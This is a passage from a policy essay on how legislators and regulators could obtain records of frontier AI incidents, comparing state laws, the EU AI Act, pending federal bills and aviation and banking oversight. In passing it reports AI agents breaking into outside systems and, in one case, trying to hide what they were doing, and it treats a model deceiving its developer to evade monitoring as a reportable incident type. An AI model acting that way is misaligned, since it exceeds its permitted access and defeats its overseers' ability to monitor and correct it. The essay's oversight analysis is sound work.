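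The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness than the deadlines. In California and New York, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in on that ground, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's break-ins probably would not have qualified.

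### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission, through its AI Office, much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to compel developers to cooperate, not only ask them.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires developers to write, or any other information it needs to check compliance (*Power to request documentation and information*). For the most capable models, this documentation includes evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. The Commission sets the deadline for replies and can fine a developer that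 gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information*.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission test a company's AI model directly. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission's *Article 92*). No American law gives an outside body this right. Such a right would, for example, let outsiders repeat Anthropic's experiments on what Mythos 5 believed.

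Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web points out, however, that it is unsettled whether the duty to report incidents covers a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It also notes that the AI Office publishes nothing, so nobody outside the office knows whether it has used its powers.

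| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Records required | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; redacted text kept for five years | Same as California | Technical documentation, including evaluation results for the most capable models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
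| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits by severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What legislators see | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027; individual incident reports if the state chooses to share them | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No right to company files under Articles 91 to 93 |

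A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe a $600 million fine in Europe for an offence that might cost it $1 million in California.

Congress can already make some use of these laws. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to "the federal government", which should include a congressional committee, although the state must first consider trade secrets and security. The clause doesn't mention the quarterly summaries on internal models, so a committee would have to seek those from the company. New York's office will be able to share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies. A committee can't compel the European Commission, but it can subpoena a developer's copies of what the developer sent to the Commission. The House Judiciary Committee has already obtained technology companies' communications with the Commission in its speech inquiry.

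### Federal proposals

Congress has passed none of the main federal proposals, and any bill still pending on January 3 will expire. In September, Mother Jones reported that most AI regulation bills had not received a committee vote.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It remains in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditor would have a right to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer could restrict copying and note-taking.

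The very largest developers would also need a reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. This is a better test than checking whether a company follows its framework, because the framework itself may be weak. The developer and reviewer would both have to keep the unredacted report and supporting materials for at least five years. Commerce could see them on request and order an extra review after an incident.

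The FRONTIER Act also drops the requirement that someone be hurt before a loss of control counts as an incident. It would probably cover the summer's break-ins as a result, though it doesn't define "loss of control". Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic understood its first three break-ins on July 24, so it would have had to tell Commerce by July 27, three days before it told the public.

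Congress would get very little of this material. It would receive anonymised yearly totals from 2028 and, within three days, a copy of any emergency order restricting a model, along with any technical assessment behind the order. It would not automatically receive incident reports or audit records. The bill also requires Commerce to limit access to incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", which a future secretary could cite when refusing a committee's request. Adding a sentence to say that the Act does not authorise anyone to withhold records from Congress would remove that excuse.

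Other proposals would add different powers:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers would have to supply code, training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and details of training on request. They could not release a covered model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. No committee appears to have voted on it.
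- Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could make a developer shut down a model after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September, The Next Web reported. An order to stop a model wouldn't by itself give anyone its records.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act has one Republican sponsor and has been with House Energy and Commerce since June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

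OpenAI and Anthropic also want federal rules. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements that would depend on a model's capabilities and include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to Business Standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He would also let the government block risky training, and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These positions should make it harder for either company to oppose independent access in principle, though both could still dispute who reads the results.

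### Has Congress overridden the state laws?

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

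The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as those the bill would override. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would leave stronger state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She also wants wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

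A comprehensive federal AI law will probably take a while. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate who spoke at a December 1 event. None of them predicted such a law within a year. Until one passes, the state laws stand unless a court blocks them.

### Lessons from air accident investigation

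People who want an investigator for AI incidents often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Its work depends on rules that are already in place when a crash happens. Airliners must carry recorders, and operators must notify the board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records. Its investigators can enter sites, inspect equipment and issue subpoenas that a court will enforce.

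The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator. It makes recommendations but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to the recommendations it receives. The law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, though they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

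Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts to NTSB investigations because they know their equipment best, but the board decides what to investigate and what to publish. When Boeing shared unreleased information about the panel investigation with reporters in June 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative material. OpenAI, by contrast, chose which dates METR and Redwood Research could examine and was able to redact their report.

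Most of these powers would transfer well to AI. A board investigating AI would need mandatory transcripts and network logs, prompt notice, a right of entry and control over its own report. The law bars the NTSB from publishing voice recordings but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly publish a model's decisions while withholding its exploit code.

The system depends on somebody noticing the accident, which can't be assumed with AI. Anthropic's January break-in went undiscovered until August, and Philadelphia police marked a false tip from the company's model as spam. An AI law would therefore have to require developers to search for incidents as well as report the ones they find.

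### Lessons from bank examiners

Government examiners inspect banks before anything goes wrong, and at the largest American banks they work all year round. The law entitles national bank examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can order a bank to change its practices. A bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas METR's team has a desk at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

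A banking provision that would be especially useful for AI lets a bank give privileged documents to its regulator and keep the privilege against everyone else. With the same protection, an AI developer could give a regulator a lawyer-led incident review without having to give it to people suing the company. Congress could also extend the protection to documents that a developer gives a congressional committee.

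Examiners also need standards to apply. Banking has had decades to develop measures such as capital ratios, which compare a bank's own funds with the risks it takes. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the December event that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. That work is unfinished, but even without an agreed measure of a model's safety, an examiner can check whether logs exist and whether staff answered alerts.

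Regulators who have access to a company's records may still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The public learned most of this after the failure, because examination findings are normally confidential. An AI law modeled on bank supervision should send the relevant committees a confidential list of serious findings that a developer has left unresolved for, say, 90 days.

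### Costs and risks

Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure rests on the association's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it is little help in estimating the cost of keeping test records. Storage would be fairly cheap. Even if each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in September had two million tokens, which is surely far too high, the text would fill about 3,800 terabytes. Storing it would cost roughly $1 million a year at a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month.

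Staff time would cost more, because people have to secure the records, answer auditors and prepare reports. Schruers also warned that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit this problem by applying most of their requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A single federal reporting form that every state accepted would help large developers too.

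Keeping records longer increases the amount of sensitive material that could be stolen. A five-year archive of successful attacks would be very valuable to a hostile government, and a central copy held by the U.S. government would create a second target. The law should leave the transcripts with the developer and send the government only an index and digital fingerprints. Inspectors could read the originals on site. Developers should be able to delete victims' passwords after warning the victims, provided they record what they deleted.

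Reporting duties may discourage companies from searching their own runs as Anthropic did, because a competitor that never searched would have nothing to report. Under SB 53, the reporting clock starts only when a company discovers an incident, so the law may give companies a slight incentive not to search.

Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI law could similarly waive fines for an incident that a developer promptly reports, while fining it heavily for concealment or failing to search. It could also bar the report itself from damages suits, as Congress did with NTSB reports. Victims could still sue using their own logs and the developer's original records.

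Governments could misuse these powers for political ends. An administration can already act without publishing its evidence, as the Commerce Department did when it shut down Anthropic's models in June. The FRONTIER Act would partly limit that power by requiring a written justification for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk and making them expire unless renewed. Commerce could still claim other grounds for an order.

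The best protection is a narrow definition of what records developers must keep and report. A law that covers tests for catastrophic risks and unauthorised actions gives officials no reason to ask how a chatbot answers questions about abortion or elections. New York's law adds another safeguard by sending its yearly report to legislative leaders of both parties and to the chair and ranking member of each relevant committee. Congress should do the same with individual incident reports, so that a chair can't use them selectively without the minority knowing.

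### Clauses that would close the gaps

The clauses below are suggestions, and several adapt provisions from the laws and bills above. The five-year retention period matches the usual time limit for prosecuting someone who lies to Congress.

| Gap in access | Clause that would close it |
|---|---|
| Nobody created the record | Developers must log prompts, settings, model outputs, tool use and network traffic whenever a frontier model acts on its own in tests or internal use |
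| The company deleted it | Developers must keep those logs, and training logs, for five years |
| Nobody outside knew about the incident | Developers must report any unauthorised access to an outside system within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt |
| The company did not look | Developers must search their runs every year, and an auditor must test the search with known incidents |
| Outsiders can't repeat a test | Developers must keep the model version involved and let government experts run it |
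| Lawyers claim privilege over the incident review | Giving the review to an inspector or a committee does not waive privilege elsewhere |
| An agency has the report but won't share it | The agency must send a copy to the chair and ranking member of each named committee within ten days |
| The company defies a House subpoena | The House can sue private companies to enforce its subpoenas, with a deadline for the court's ruling |
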